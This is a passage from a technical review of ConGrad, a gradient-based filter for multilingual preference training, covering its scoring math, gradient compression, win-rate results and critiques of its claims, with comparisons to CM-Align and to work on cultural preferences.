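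### The score depends only on direction

ConGrad scores every new pair by the cosine similarity between the pair's own gradient and the consensus. The length difference $\Delta$ doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it disappears from the derivative except inside $\sigma$. The gradient of the loss on a pair is

$$\nabla\ell = w\,d, \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma(-m-\alpha\Delta), \qquad d = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x).$$

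Since $w$ is a positive number, it cancels in the cosine:

$$\cos(w d,\, g_{\text{pc}}) = \frac{w\,\langle d, g_{\text{pc}}\rangle}{w\,\|d\|\,\|g_{\text{pc}}\|} = \cos(d,\, g_{\text{pc}}).$$

Two pairs with the same direction $d$ therefore get the same score, even if the model already orders one correctly and the other wrongly. The length of $d$ also cancels, so the score doesn't measure how much a step on a pair would change the model.

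This cancellation is useful because ranking pairs by the plain inner product would favour pairs with short chosen responses. According to the preprint, the model from the end of the previous round serves as the reference model and also scores the new pairs. During scoring, $m$ is therefore zero for every pair, and the weights differ only through the length term.

Length can still influence selection in two ways. First, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response contributes more terms to $d$ and can change its direction. Second, the length-penalty weights do not cancel in the minibatch gradients, so pairs with concise chosen responses count for more there. This affects the consensus through the moving averages.

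### Four pairs in the two-language example

Suppose language A has four new pairs, whose gradients all have length 1. ConGrad compares each gradient with the consensus $(1.92, 2.24)$ and keeps the top half of the pairs.

| Pair's gradient | Score | Inner product with A's average | Inner product with B's average | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.76 | 0 | 0.8 | yes |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.65 | 3.0 | -0.6 | yes |
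| $(-0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.22 | -1.8 | 1.0 | no |
| $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 0.07 | 2.4 | -0.96 | no |

ConGrad keeps the pair with gradient $(1,0)$ even though it conflicts with language B. By the weighted-sum formula, the pair's inner product with the consensus is $1.2 \times 3.0 + 2.8 \times (-0.6) = 1.92$, so it passes. The gain for A outweighs the harm to B, despite B's larger weight.

A high score therefore means that a pair helps the languages on balance, weighted by $w_l$. A filter could instead require the pair's gradient to have a non-negative inner product with each language's average gradient. In the example, only the pair with gradient $(0,1)$ would pass. With ten languages and noisy gradients, this filter might leave very few pairs.

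All four scores are positive, so a cutoff at zero would have kept every pair. ConGrad always keeps half of the pairs, even if all of them agree with the consensus or all of them conflict with it.

Filtering may also change the direction of training very little. The gradients of the two pairs that ConGrad keeps sum to $(1,1)$, and those of all four sum to $(1.2,1.2)$, which points the same way. The average over the kept pairs is two thirds longer than the average over all four. With other pairs, the direction would change, but the example shows that dropping low-scoring pairs doesn't by itself steer the model away from conflict.

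The example's scores are probably much higher than real ones. In Rao and Rachuri's study of image tasks, the gradients of two individual pairs from the same task had a mean cosine of at most 0.04. If gradients of text pairs are as noisy, the earlier noise model implies that a pair's gradient would have a cosine of only about 0.2 even with its language's true average gradient. Li and colleagues do not report how the scores are distributed.

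### Low scores without a conflict between languages

Mistakes by the judge can also produce low scores. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses a pair's gradient and the sign of its score. If the judge had preferred the worse response in the pair with gradient $(1,0)$, the score would be -0.65 instead of 0.65. ConGrad would be right to drop the pair, but the low score would come from the labelling error, not from conflict between languages. The score can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from a correctly labelled one that conflicts with the consensus. Mislabelled pairs could be common in self-rewarding training, where small models grade their own work.

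### Quotas and an old reference

ConGrad ranks the pairs separately in each language and keeps the top 50% of each. A single ranking across all languages could remove most of the pairs in a language whose gradients differ from the rest, even though the method is meant to protect such a language. Keeping the same share of each language also preserves the proportions between them, including the shortage of English pairs caused by ties. However, a pair can be kept in one language with a score that would have eliminated it in another.

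ConGrad's reference direction is always out of date, because it comes from gradients recorded during the previous round of training but is compared with gradients from the model at the end of that round. By then, the model has already moved some way in that direction. Selecting pairs that agree with it favours further movement the same way, somewhat like momentum in an optimiser. If the updates that would most help each language change quickly between rounds, the filter could favour pairs that are no longer the most useful.

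From round three onwards, the filter's earlier selections also affect the reference it uses. The model trains only on selected pairs, so only their gradients enter the moving averages. If the filter removes a direction in round two, that direction adds nothing new to the consensus for round three and can remain in it only through older gradients. Li and colleagues list selecting only once per round as a limitation and suggest filtering during training, which would take more computation. This would make the reference more current, but the filter would still influence it as long as the averages came only from selected pairs.

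### Compressing the averages

Ten language averages for a model with 2 billion parameters would take about 40 GB at two bytes per entry. Li and colleagues therefore compress the averages, and the published paper uses a different compression method from the preprint.

The preprint compresses gradients with a fixed random projection. For a weight matrix with $m$ columns, ConGrad draws a random $r \times m$ matrix $P$, where $r$ is much smaller than $m$. It compresses each gradient $g$ to $gP^\top$, averages the compressed gradients, and multiplies the result by $P$ at the end of the round to restore the original size. $P$ doesn't need to be stored because a fixed random seed reproduces it. Since the projection is linear, averaging the compressed gradients gives the same result as compressing their average.

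The preprint claims that the recovered gradient represents the original direction very well. For a Gaussian random matrix, however, the expected cosine is only about $\sqrt{r/(m+r)}$. With 4,096 columns and $r = 64$, that is 0.12. The method can still rank pairs, because

$$\langle g_i,\; G P^\top P\rangle = \langle g_i P^\top,\; G P^\top\rangle .$$

The inner product of a pair's gradient with the recovered average equals the inner product of their compressed versions. Random projection preserves inner products on average, so the recovered vector can be a usable reference for comparing pairs, even though it would be a poor direction for a training step.

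The published version looks for the directions in which the gradient is largest. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into ranked components, finds them exactly. *Lotus* (2026) describes the same choice in memory-efficient training, where Flora uses random projections and GaLore uses the decomposition. Power iteration approximates these directions with less computation. *PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019) used it to reduce the data that processors exchange during training. In the paper's test, compressing the gradients this way and exchanging them between 16 processors took 105 milliseconds, while the decomposition alone took 673.

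To compress a gradient matrix $M$, power iteration starts with a narrow matrix $Q$ of $r$ columns and repeats two multiplications:

$$P \leftarrow \text{orthonormalise}(MQ), \qquad Q \leftarrow M^\top P .$$

The product $PQ^\top$ then approximates $M$. (This $P$ is unrelated to the random matrix above.) If $M$ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $r=1$, and the iteration starts at $(1,1)$, then $P$ points along $(3,1)$ after one iteration, $(27,1)$ after two and $(243,1)$ after three, which is almost the dominant direction, $(1,0)$. ConGrad uses three iterations. PowerSGD uses one and starts from the previous training step's result. *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) points out that this assumes the gradient's main directions change slowly.

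For each new minibatch gradient, ConGrad rebuilds the language's average from its two factors, adds the new gradient and compresses the result again. It does this for one weight matrix at a time, so only one full-size average is in memory at once. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $r=64$, the factors take 1/32 of the space of the full matrix.

This compression is nonlinear, unlike the random projection, and repeated rounding can distort the average. A weak but steady component of a language's gradient may fall below the cutoff at each update and never build up. Vogels and colleagues correct for this by saving what the compression discards and adding it to the next gradient. The published ConGrad algorithm does not include this correction.

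### Accuracy and cost

At rank 64, the setting in the main experiments, the compressed gradients have an average cosine of about 0.8 with the full ones, or an angle of about 37 degrees. Because $PQ^\top$ is a projection of the original matrix, a cosine of 0.8 means it retains 64% of the squared length.

The effect on the scores depends on where the error lies. If it is unrelated to the pairs' gradients, it multiplies every score by about 0.8 and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the worst case, a pair with a true score of 0.65 could get anything from 0.06 to 0.98. Pairs whose gradients lie mainly in the discarded directions get scores that are too close to zero, which could look like a lack of agreement with the consensus.

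Li and colleagues tested how accurate the filter must be by lowering the rank of the gradient compression on Llama3-8B. The win rate against the seed model was 73.2% at rank 64, 72.6% at 32, 72.3% at 16 and 71.9% at 8, but fell to 67.5% at rank 4. They attribute the stability at the higher ranks to keeping half of the pairs, which requires only a roughly correct ranking. The result at rank 4 is only a point above training without a filter, so most of the benefit disappears when the compression is too coarse. This is some evidence that the gradients' directions carry useful information, though Li and colleagues report no repeated runs of the test.

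Switching from random projection to power iteration raised the best win rate only slightly, from 72.6% to 73.2% for Llama and from 68.6% to 69.2% for Gemma. The gap was much larger in an image-classification test by Vogels and colleagues, where rank-2 PowerSGD reached 94.4% accuracy and a random low-rank scheme reached 75.9%. But their test used the compressed gradients to update the model, whereas ConGrad uses them only to rank pairs. Also, only PowerSGD had the correction for discarded parts in that test.

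For Gemma2-2B, the compressed gradients of ten languages take 3.3 GB per GPU. Computing and scoring the pairs' gradients adds 70 seconds to each round, and maintaining the averages adds 22 seconds to DPO training. Li and colleagues put the total time at about 1.1 times that without filtering.

ConGrad's overhead looks small because writing and judging the responses takes 546 of the 715 seconds in an unfiltered round. With a ready-made preference dataset, only the DPO training would remain, and ConGrad would raise its time from 169 to 261 seconds, or by about half. These figures may overstate the overhead because they appear to compare DPO training on equal numbers of pairs, whereas a filtered round uses half as many.

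### Why filter instead of projecting every update

Li and colleagues say they filter data mainly to save memory and computation. Standard PCGrad needs a full gradient for every language at every step, so the memory for gradients and the number of backward passes (the computations that produce them) grow with the number of languages. ConGrad runs the projection once per round, on gradient averages collected during ordinary training. Li and colleagues also want to avoid the instability that editing gradients directly can cause.

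ConGrad uses fewer computing resources than PCGrad but lacks its control over the step. With two languages whose gradients are not exactly opposed, a small enough plain gradient step along the PCGrad sum lowers both losses. ConGrad's steps follow the gradients of the selected pairs, one language at a time, and these gradients can conflict with those of other languages, as the pair with gradient $(1,0)$ does. ConGrad is also limited to the gradient directions of the existing pairs. If every German pair conflicted with Korean, filtering could keep the half that conflicted least, whereas projection could remove the conflicting component from all of them.

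In an appendix, Li and colleagues connect ConGrad to Pareto optimality, the state in which no language can improve without another getting worse. They say it seeks a direction that improves or maintains every language's objective, though they call the implementation heuristic. The algorithm doesn't guarantee that it finds one. With more than two languages, the consensus can conflict with one of them, and a gradient that agrees with the consensus can still conflict with a particular language. ConGrad therefore has to be judged by how the trained models perform.

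## What the ConGrad experiments found

In the last of the five training rounds, ConGrad had the highest win rate of any method Li and colleagues tested, on both models. Its gain over unfiltered training is fairly clear, but its lead over a much simpler filter, which keeps the pairs with the largest reward margin, is small enough to be partly noise. The experiments don't show whether either gain comes from less interference between languages.

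### The set-up

The training prompts come from AlpaGasus, a collection of about 9,000 English instructions. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 at random and used Google Translate to translate them into Italian, Chinese, Portuguese, Korean, Spanish, German, Arabic, Japanese and French. For joint training, they split the prompts evenly between the ten languages. They also trained a separate model for each language on all 1,000 prompts in that language. Both kinds of run use the same number of prompts, but a separate run has ten times as many in its own language.

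After each round, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the seed model's on the Aya evaluation suite, a set of open-ended prompts in many languages. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, the suite has 250 human-written prompts in each of seven languages and 200 translated prompts in each of 24. The win rates for individual languages are consistent with test sets of about that size.

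From round two onwards, each filter keeps half of the new pairs. Besides ConGrad, Li and colleagues tried random selection (averaged over three runs) and filters based on the gap in length between the chosen and rejected responses and on the reward margin, which is the gap between the two scores the model gave its own responses. They read a large margin as a sign of the model's confidence in its judgment. For every filter except random selection, they also ran the reverse version, which keeps the half the filter would discard.

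### Win rates by round

Joint training is unfiltered in round one, so all the joint runs start from the same win rates, 57.57% for Llama3-8B and 57.80% for Gemma2-2B. Separate training starts at 56.25% for Llama and 49.14% for Gemma. Llama's win rates in the later rounds, averaged over the ten languages, are as follows.

| Llama3-8B | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 61.16 | 63.80 | 65.79 | 66.08 |
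| Joint, unfiltered | 60.94 | 61.75 | 64.42 | 66.52 |
| Random half | 61.56 | 64.06 | 65.21 | 66.32 |
| Largest length gap | 60.33 | 59.88 | 61.11 | 67.03 |
| Smallest length gap | 58.19 | 59.13 | 61.55 | 63.57 |
| Largest reward margin | 64.66 | 67.23 | 70.39 | 70.64 |
| Smallest reward margin | 59.40 | 57.11 | 58.32 | 57.27 |
| Highest ConGrad score | 64.93 | 66.58 | 69.99 | 73.22 |
| Lowest ConGrad score | 56.14 | 58.03 | 57.94 | 64.25 |

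The Gemma runs are less steady.

| Gemma2-2B | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 46.98 | 43.01 | 39.09 | 38.11 |
| Joint, unfiltered | 57.93 | 57.31 | 57.51 | 59.53 |
| Random half | 56.27 | 57.98 | 54.25 | 57.25 |
| Largest length gap | 58.83 | 58.84 | 58.94 | 59.52 |
| Smallest length gap | 51.56 | 58.94 | 52.66 | 54.29 |
| Largest reward margin | 61.49 | 63.73 | 67.72 | 61.82 |
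| Smallest reward margin | 50.09 | 45.18 | 44.67 | 40.90 |
| Highest ConGrad score | 60.31 | 65.54 | 69.22 | 66.36 |
| Lowest ConGrad score | 51.69 | 56.69 | 54.35 | 56.34 |

ConGrad beats unfiltered joint training in every filtered round on both models. On Llama, its lead grows from 4.0 points in round two to 6.7 in round five. For Gemma, Li and colleagues compare ConGrad's 69.22% from round four with joint training's 59.53% from round five. ConGrad leads by 11.7 points in round four and 6.8 in round five. Comparing each run's best round is defensible, but here the best round is known only from the test results. A developer who had decided in advance to run ConGrad for five rounds would have got the model that scored 66.36%.

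The amount of data doesn't explain the gain. Training on a random half of the pairs gave almost the same result as training on all of them for Llama, and a slightly worse result for Gemma.

Li and colleagues also tried two methods that keep all the pairs but change how often or when the model trains on each language. One adjusts how often each language is sampled based on the model's reward margins. The other trains on the stronger languages first and then on all ten. Both gave small gains on Gemma (60.85% and 62.51% in round five) and almost none on Llama, where the first method reached 66.54%. The main table lists 66.67% for the second method on Llama, but that method's scores for the ten languages average 67.67%.

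### The lead over reward margin

The abstract describes ConGrad as consistently better than strong baselines. But selecting the data with the largest reward margins did better in three of the eight filtered rounds (rounds three and four on Llama and round two on Gemma). Averaged over all eight, ConGrad leads by about one point. Its lead is largest in round five, at 2.6 points on Llama and 4.5 on Gemma. Much of the Gemma lead is due to the reward-margin run, which lost almost six points in that round.

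Sampling error alone makes the 2.6-point Llama lead uncertain. With 200 to 250 prompts per language and a win rate near 70%, the standard error is about 3 points for one language and about 1 point for the average of ten. For the difference between two methods, it is about 1.4 points if their errors are independent. It should be somewhat smaller than that, because every method answers the same prompts and is compared against the same seed answers. The Llama lead is therefore around two standard errors, while the 6.7-point gain over unfiltered training is much larger than the sampling error.

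That calculation covers only the choice of test prompts. Training the same model twice would also give different results, because the model samples new responses each time. Li and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, even for the three runs with random selection, but there are some hints in the tables that it is large. On Gemma, the run that kept the smallest length gaps went from 51.56% to 58.94% and back to 52.66% in successive rounds. On Llama, the run with the lowest ConGrad scores gained 6.3 points between rounds four and five after barely moving for three rounds.

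The 2025 preprint by Li and colleagues offers another rough check because it describes the same experiments with a different way of compressing the gradients. ConGrad's win rate for Llama in round two was 61.88% in the preprint and 64.93% in the published version. This three-point difference, which may come from the compression or simply from running the method again, is as large as most of the differences between ConGrad and the reward-margin filter.

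The reward-margin baseline could probably be stronger, too. With whole-number scores, a margin can take only five values, so many pairs must be tied at the cutoff. Averaging several scores per response would separate the pairs better. Calculating the reward margin also takes almost no extra computation, because the scores already exist.

### Results by language

These are Llama's win rates in round five.

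| Language | Separate | Joint, unfiltered | Largest reward margin | Highest ConGrad score | Lowest ConGrad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 52.50 | 61.75 | 69.75 | 71.00 | 69.00 |
| Chinese | 71.20 | 64.60 | 76.91 | 74.50 | 65.26 |
| Portuguese | 59.20 | 66.00 | 70.40 | 75.40 | 62.80 |
| English | 55.75 | 54.56 | 58.93 | 57.14 | 60.12 |
| Korean | 76.00 | 75.00 | 78.25 | 82.25 | 65.00 |
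| Spanish | 60.64 | 67.82 | 71.50 | 72.75 | 61.31 |
| German | 64.00 | 63.00 | 66.25 | 71.50 | 63.50 |
| Arabic | 71.26 | 63.98 | 59.45 | 65.16 | 61.00 |
| Japanese | 76.50 | 74.00 | 76.50 | 82.00 | 67.00 |
| French | 73.76 | 74.50 | 78.47 | 80.50 | 67.50 |

ConGrad improved on unfiltered joint training in all ten languages. Arabic gained the least. It scored 71.26% when trained alone, fell to 63.98% in joint training and recovered only to 65.16% with ConGrad. Keeping the examples with the largest length gaps raised Arabic further, to 69.49%, while keeping those with the largest reward margins made it worse.

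English did best, at 60.12%, when the model trained on the pairs that ConGrad would have discarded. This is weak evidence that the consensus discards what English needs, because the difference from normal ConGrad is three points, about the standard error of a single score. The order is also reversed in the preprint by Li and colleagues, with 57.94% for the highest-scoring pairs and 53.57% for the lowest. Between the preprint and the later version, the score for the lowest-scoring pairs rose from 60.00% to 69.00% in Italian and fell from 73.75% to 65.00% in Korean. Individual cells of this table are best read as rough indications.

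The per-language figures for Gemma are harder to use because the published table mixes results from different rounds. It is labelled "fourth round", but only the averages for ConGrad and for selection by largest reward margin match that round in the main results. The unfiltered row comes from round five, and the row for separate training comes from round one. In the two rows that match, ConGrad is ahead in seven languages, with its largest lead in Japanese (76.00% against 69.25%), and behind in Italian, Spanish and Arabic.

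The win rates also can't be used to compare quality across languages. They measure improvement over the seed model, and a seed model that writes poor Korean is easier to beat in Korean than in English. Llama's win rates of 82.25% in Korean and 57.14% in English therefore don't mean that its Korean is better than its English.

### Languages outside the original ten

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, which none of the training pairs used. Llama's average over the three languages in round five was 72.6% with ConGrad, 71.9% with selection by largest reward margin and 66.8% without a filter. On Gemma, ConGrad led reward margin by 4.4 points in round four (68.4% against 64.0%) and by under one point in round five.

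A second test added four languages to the training mix: Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovenian and Slovak. Llama's tokeniser has little dedicated vocabulary for them.

| Method | Latvian | Lithuanian | Slovenian | Slovak | Average of the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, unfiltered | 69.50 | 74.25 | 74.25 | 68.00 | 67.7 |
| Largest reward margin | 74.25 | 73.00 | 74.25 | 75.75 | 69.5 |
| Highest ConGrad score | 76.50 | 75.50 | 81.00 | 78.75 | 73.2 |

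This is the best evidence that ConGrad does something a reward-margin filter can't. ConGrad leads in all four new languages, by 3.6 points on average, and by about as much in the original ten. But the evidence comes from one run of each method on one model. Li and colleagues also describe their languages as relatively balanced and leave severely low-resource languages as an open challenge.

### How much to keep, and what happens to general knowledge

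Keeping half of the pairs worked best for Llama, although other proportions gave similar results. In Gemma's best round, keeping a quarter worked best. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma, as the weaker model, scores its responses less reliably, so a stricter filter removes more bad labels. Label noise would then explain the result without any conflict between languages.

To check for an alignment tax, they tested both models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, with five solved examples in each prompt. Global MMLU covers a wide range of subjects in all ten languages, and the multilingual ARC Challenge has school science questions in eight of them. The accuracies after round five were:

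| Method | Llama, Global MMLU | Llama, ARC | Gemma, Global MMLU | Gemma, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 48.67 | 72.23 | 38.88 | 62.85 |
| Joint, unfiltered | 49.47 | 72.57 | 40.48 | 64.03 |
| Largest reward margin | 48.28 | 72.09 | 42.48 | 64.48 |
| Highest ConGrad score | 48.90 | 72.28 | 39.18 | 63.38 |

ConGrad scored slightly above the seed model on every test, so there was no alignment tax in the strict sense. It also scored 0.3 to 1.3 points below unfiltered training on every test, so filtering for agreement between languages lost some of the small improvement in general accuracy that plain joint training had produced. The reward-margin filter had no consistent effect on these tests. It lowered Llama's scores a little and raised Gemma's Global MMLU score by 3.6 points.

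### Does the gain come from less interference?

Li and colleagues infer from ConGrad's advantage over unfiltered training that negative interference is present and that the filter reduces it. The comparison between joint and separate training offers little support for this inference. If interference between languages were a large problem, joint training should do worse than separate training. On Llama the two score about the same, at 66.52% and 66.08%, even though each language in the joint run had only a tenth as many prompts. On Gemma, joint training is better by 21 points in round five, mostly because separate training makes the model steadily worse. Li and colleagues interpret these Gemma results as positive transfer from the stronger languages.

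An average can hide losses in particular languages. A proposed test for this is whether high-resource languages do worse in joint training than alone. On Llama, English lost 1.2 points and German lost 1.0, both far too little to distinguish from chance. Chinese lost 6.6 points. Arabic lost 7.3, but it had 1,000 prompts in the separate run and only 100 in the joint one, so either interference or the shortage of Arabic data could explain the loss. All four Romance languages improved in joint training, which fits transfer between related languages. Isolating interference would require training on the same 100 Arabic prompts with and without the other nine languages.

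ConGrad did not help most where joint training had done the most harm, though it should have if it worked by removing interference. Italian gained 9.25 points from joint training, so it showed no interference to remove, and then gained another 9.25 from ConGrad. Arabic lost the most from joint training and recovered the least. Across the ten languages, the correlation between the loss from joint training and the gain from ConGrad is about -0.3. Ten noisy points can't establish a negative relation, but they show no sign of the expected positive one.

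These results don't rule out interference. Transfer between languages could improve performance in every language while gradient conflicts reduce the gain, so joint training could match separate training despite interference. Measuring the conflicts would test this directly, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the languages' gradients conflicted or whether conflicts became rarer after filtering. They give two examples of discarded pairs instead.

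A simpler explanation is that ConGrad's filter removes bad labels, since mislabelled pairs have reversed gradients and tend to score low even if no languages conflict. The reward-margin filter targets bad labels and doesn't compare languages, yet it achieves a large share of ConGrad's gain over unfiltered training. On Llama, that share is about 60% in round five. On Gemma, it is nearly 90% in round four and a third in round five.

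In one Llama round, each filter kept 394 pairs. Li and colleagues report in their preprint that both filters kept 214 of the same pairs (54%), where two unrelated filters would have shared 197 (50%). They take this as a sign that ConGrad removes some noisy pairs and that the two filters might work well together. The small overlap means that ConGrad uses information the reward margin lacks. But that information could be about labels, since the model can be confidently wrong, and a confident mistake has a large reward margin and a reversed gradient.

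The results of training on the discarded half of the data depended on the filter. Training on the pairs with the smallest reward margins left Llama at 57.27% after five rounds, no better than after one, and took Gemma well below its seed model. Training Llama on the pairs with the lowest ConGrad scores still brought it to 64.25%, two points below unfiltered training, so many of the pairs that ConGrad rejects seem to be usable. However, the reverse version of ConGrad is hard to interpret. If it follows the published algorithm, the low-scoring pairs from round two shape the consensus for round three, and the pairs furthest from that consensus may be good.

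A control that needs little compute would be more informative than any of these comparisons. It would score each pair against the average gradient of its own language and keep the top half. This would filter out pairs that disagree with the rest of their language, including mislabelled ones, without using other languages. If the control matched ConGrad, the part of the method that deals with conflict would be unnecessary, whereas a clear advantage for ConGrad could be attributed to the cross-language comparison.

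### One judge, and models from 2024

Every win rate above depends on GPT-4o as the judge, and automatic judges are not very consistent across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges the same content in several languages and treated the verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The average was about 0.3 for a group of judges that included GPT-4o, according to the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge model without special training had kappas between 0.20 and 0.55 on six datasets.

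Most of these figures concern verdicts on single answers, while GPT-4o compared two answers at a time. Comparison seems to be easier. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* lists one evaluation in which agreement between models and humans was 0.49 for pairwise comparison and 0.31 for direct scoring. Llama and Gemma had to score their own responses directly, which is another reason to expect many wrong labels in the training pairs.

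An inconsistent judge distorts comparisons between methods less than comparisons between languages, because the same judge scores all the methods on the same prompts. A bias in the judge could still favour one method. If GPT-4o tends to pick longer answers, for instance, a filter that lengthens answers will look better than it is. Li and colleagues penalise length in training but don't report the length of the final answers or correct the win rates for it.

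Both seed models and the judge date from 2024, and the larger seed model has 8 billion parameters. A stronger model that scores its own responses more accurately would leave fewer bad labels to filter out. ConGrad's gain should therefore shrink as models improve if label noise accounts for most of it, but there is less reason to expect this if the gain is due to conflict between languages.

### CM-Align: choosing better pairs without gradients

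*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) targets the quality of the pairs directly. It chooses which responses to pair, using agreement with English as the standard.

CM-Align has the model write 30 responses to the same prompt in each of five languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian). It picks the English response that agrees best with the other English ones as the reference. In every language, it then labels the response most consistent with the reference as chosen and the least consistent as rejected. It judges consistency by whether the final answers match for mathematics, by a similarity score between programs for code, and by the cosine similarity between embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) for general instructions. The model then trains on these pairs for one round, using DPO plus a term that raises the probability of the chosen responses.

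Zhang and colleagues trained three models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Li and colleagues also used. The table gives Llama's averages over all test languages, including some not in the training data. The first two columns are percentages of problems solved, and the third is a win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo, corrected for length.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | Code | General instructions |
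|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.92 | 38.94 | 44.09 |
| Random chosen and rejected responses | 56.76 | 32.29 | 46.88 |
| LIDR | 54.52 | 42.42 | 42.65 |
| MAPO | 60.16 | 49.13 | 51.15 |
| CM-Align | 61.20 | 53.31 | 55.26 |

MAPO and LIDR are earlier methods that also lean on English. MAPO ranks responses by how probable a translation model finds them as counterparts of the English response. LIDR takes a translation of the English response as the chosen one and the model's original answer in the other language as the rejected one. (The random baseline here assigns the labels at random, so it is much harsher than random selection in the ConGrad experiments, which kept correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs alike.)

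In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues could check the labels. For Llama-3-8B, 79% of CM-Align's pairs had a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one, compared with 17% for MAPO and 13% for random labels. CM-Align solved only one percentage point more of the problems than MAPO, though, despite having more than four times its share of accurate pairs. ConGrad's experiments don't include a check of label accuracy.

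The results depend heavily on how consistency is measured. When Zhang and colleagues applied the embedding similarity to mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 57.76%, below its 58.80% before training. With the final-answer criterion, it reached 65.12%. Two solutions can read almost the same but end in different numbers. Open-ended instructions have no final answer to compare, and a response that differs from the English reference for good reason would count as inconsistent.

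CM-Align improved joint training in several languages without measuring or resolving any gradient conflict, which gives some support to the label-noise interpretation of ConGrad. There is no head-to-head comparison of the two methods. Zhang and colleagues did not include ConGrad among their baselines, and Li and colleagues do not cite CM-Align. The published win rates aren't comparable either, because one set is against GPT-3.5-Turbo after one round and the other is against the seed model after five. A developer could use CM-Align to form the pairs and ConGrad to filter them, and testing that combination would show whether filtering by gradient still helps once the labels are good.

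## When a conflicting pair is a cultural preference

ConGrad always drops half of each language's pairs, however accurate the labels are. Some of the dropped pairs may be correctly labelled and reflect what speakers of one language want and others don't. Li and colleagues print two of the lowest-scoring pairs and describe both in roughly these terms.

One pair is in Chinese and asks for a description of a special occasion dinner. The chosen response describes a family reunion with dumplings and a grandmother's secret recipe, and the rejected one describes a banquet with roast beef and gem-encrusted walls. Li and colleagues call the pair "valid data" but say that its gradient opposes a "Western-centric consensus". The other pair is in English and asks for a funny slogan for an ice cream shop. The chosen response relies on puns such as "Melt your heart", which don't translate, so they argue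 that its gradient may be noise for Chinese or German. They consider removing both pairs a benefit, because training can then focus on what carries over between languages.

When training steps are limited, it makes sense to use them on examples that help every language. But the filter may also be removing something that Chinese speakers rightly want. In that case, the "interference" is a preference that speakers of other languages don't share.

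Li and colleagues say that conflicts come mainly from cultural differences and untranslatable language, but two examples can't establish this, and they give no counts and no scores for the two pairs. The model, not a Chinese speaker, chose the family dinner, using a rubric in English. It may have scored the banquet lower just because gem-encrusted walls are unrealistic, and a preference for realistic answers is hardly specific to Chinese.

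### How a sum over languages favours the majority

The consensus gradient is a sum with one term for each language. Similar gradients reinforce one another, so together they can outweigh the gradient of a language that differs from them.

Suppose there are three similar languages and one distinct language, and the model has three parameters. The first controls a custom on which the distinct language differs from the rest, the second controls clarity, which everyone wants, and the third controls something irrelevant. Each similar language has the average gradient $(2,1,0)$, and the distinct one has $(-2,1,0)$. Their inner product is $-3$, so they conflict. PCGrad changes them to $(0.8,1.6,0)$ and $(-0.8,1.6,0)$, and summing over the four languages gives the consensus $(1.6,6.4,0)$.

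Suppose every language now has four new pairs, each affecting one parameter. A pair about the local custom has the gradient $(1,0,0)$ in a similar language and $(-1,0,0)$ in the distinct one.

| What the pair teaches | Score in a similar language | Kept | Score in the distinct language | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer answers | 0.97 | yes | 0.97 | yes |
| The local custom | 0.24 | yes | -0.24 | no |
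| Something irrelevant | 0 | no | 0 | yes |
| Less clear answers (a wrong label) | -0.97 | no | -0.97 | no |

The two kinds of custom pair are equally valid and differ only in how many languages share the custom. PCGrad reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Without its projection, the consensus would be $(4,4,0)$ and the custom pairs would score 0.71 and -0.71. With nine similar languages instead of three, they score 0.37 and -0.37 even after projection.

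A small descent step along this consensus gradient would still lower the distinct language's average loss, because the consensus gradient has a positive inner product (3.2) with that language's average gradient. PCGrad therefore works as intended, since it is meant to protect the average, which clearer answers can improve, but not each preference included in it.

The quota for each language guarantees that two of the distinct language's four pairs are kept, but it doesn't affect which two. Here, an irrelevant pair is kept instead of the custom pair.

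The effect can also grow from one round to the next. If each round recomputes the averages from only the kept pairs, the similar languages each average $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and the distinct language averages $(0,0.5,0.5)$. The averages no longer conflict, so PCGrad leaves them unchanged, and the distinct language's custom pair now scores -0.59. A fall in measured conflict would therefore be poor evidence that the filter had reconciled the languages.

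ConGrad's real consensus may be like this. Six of its ten languages are Romance or Germanic, and gradients clustered by language family in the translation models of the Gradient Vaccine study. All the prompts were also originally in English. But English gets no extra weight in the sum, and English pairs can be discarded too, as the pun was.

A large model can also learn one custom for Chinese prompts and another for French ones. The gradients for the two customs would then be nearly at right angles, and the Chinese pair would score close to zero, which might still put it in the bottom half. On Llama, ConGrad's win rates were highest in Korean and Japanese, which would be surprising if the method generally harmed non-European languages. But those win rates measure overall quality as judged by GPT-4o, so they could be high even if answers to culture-specific questions got worse.

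### Do preferences differ by language community?

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) was an early attempt to separate shared from local preferences, focused on harmful content. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote prompts that might draw harmful answers from a model. They labelled each harm as global if people anywhere would recognise it, or local if understanding it required cultural or historical context. In one Filipino prompt, the writer asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines with little access to schooling, shouldn't be educated. Of the 7,419 prompts, 34% were local. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

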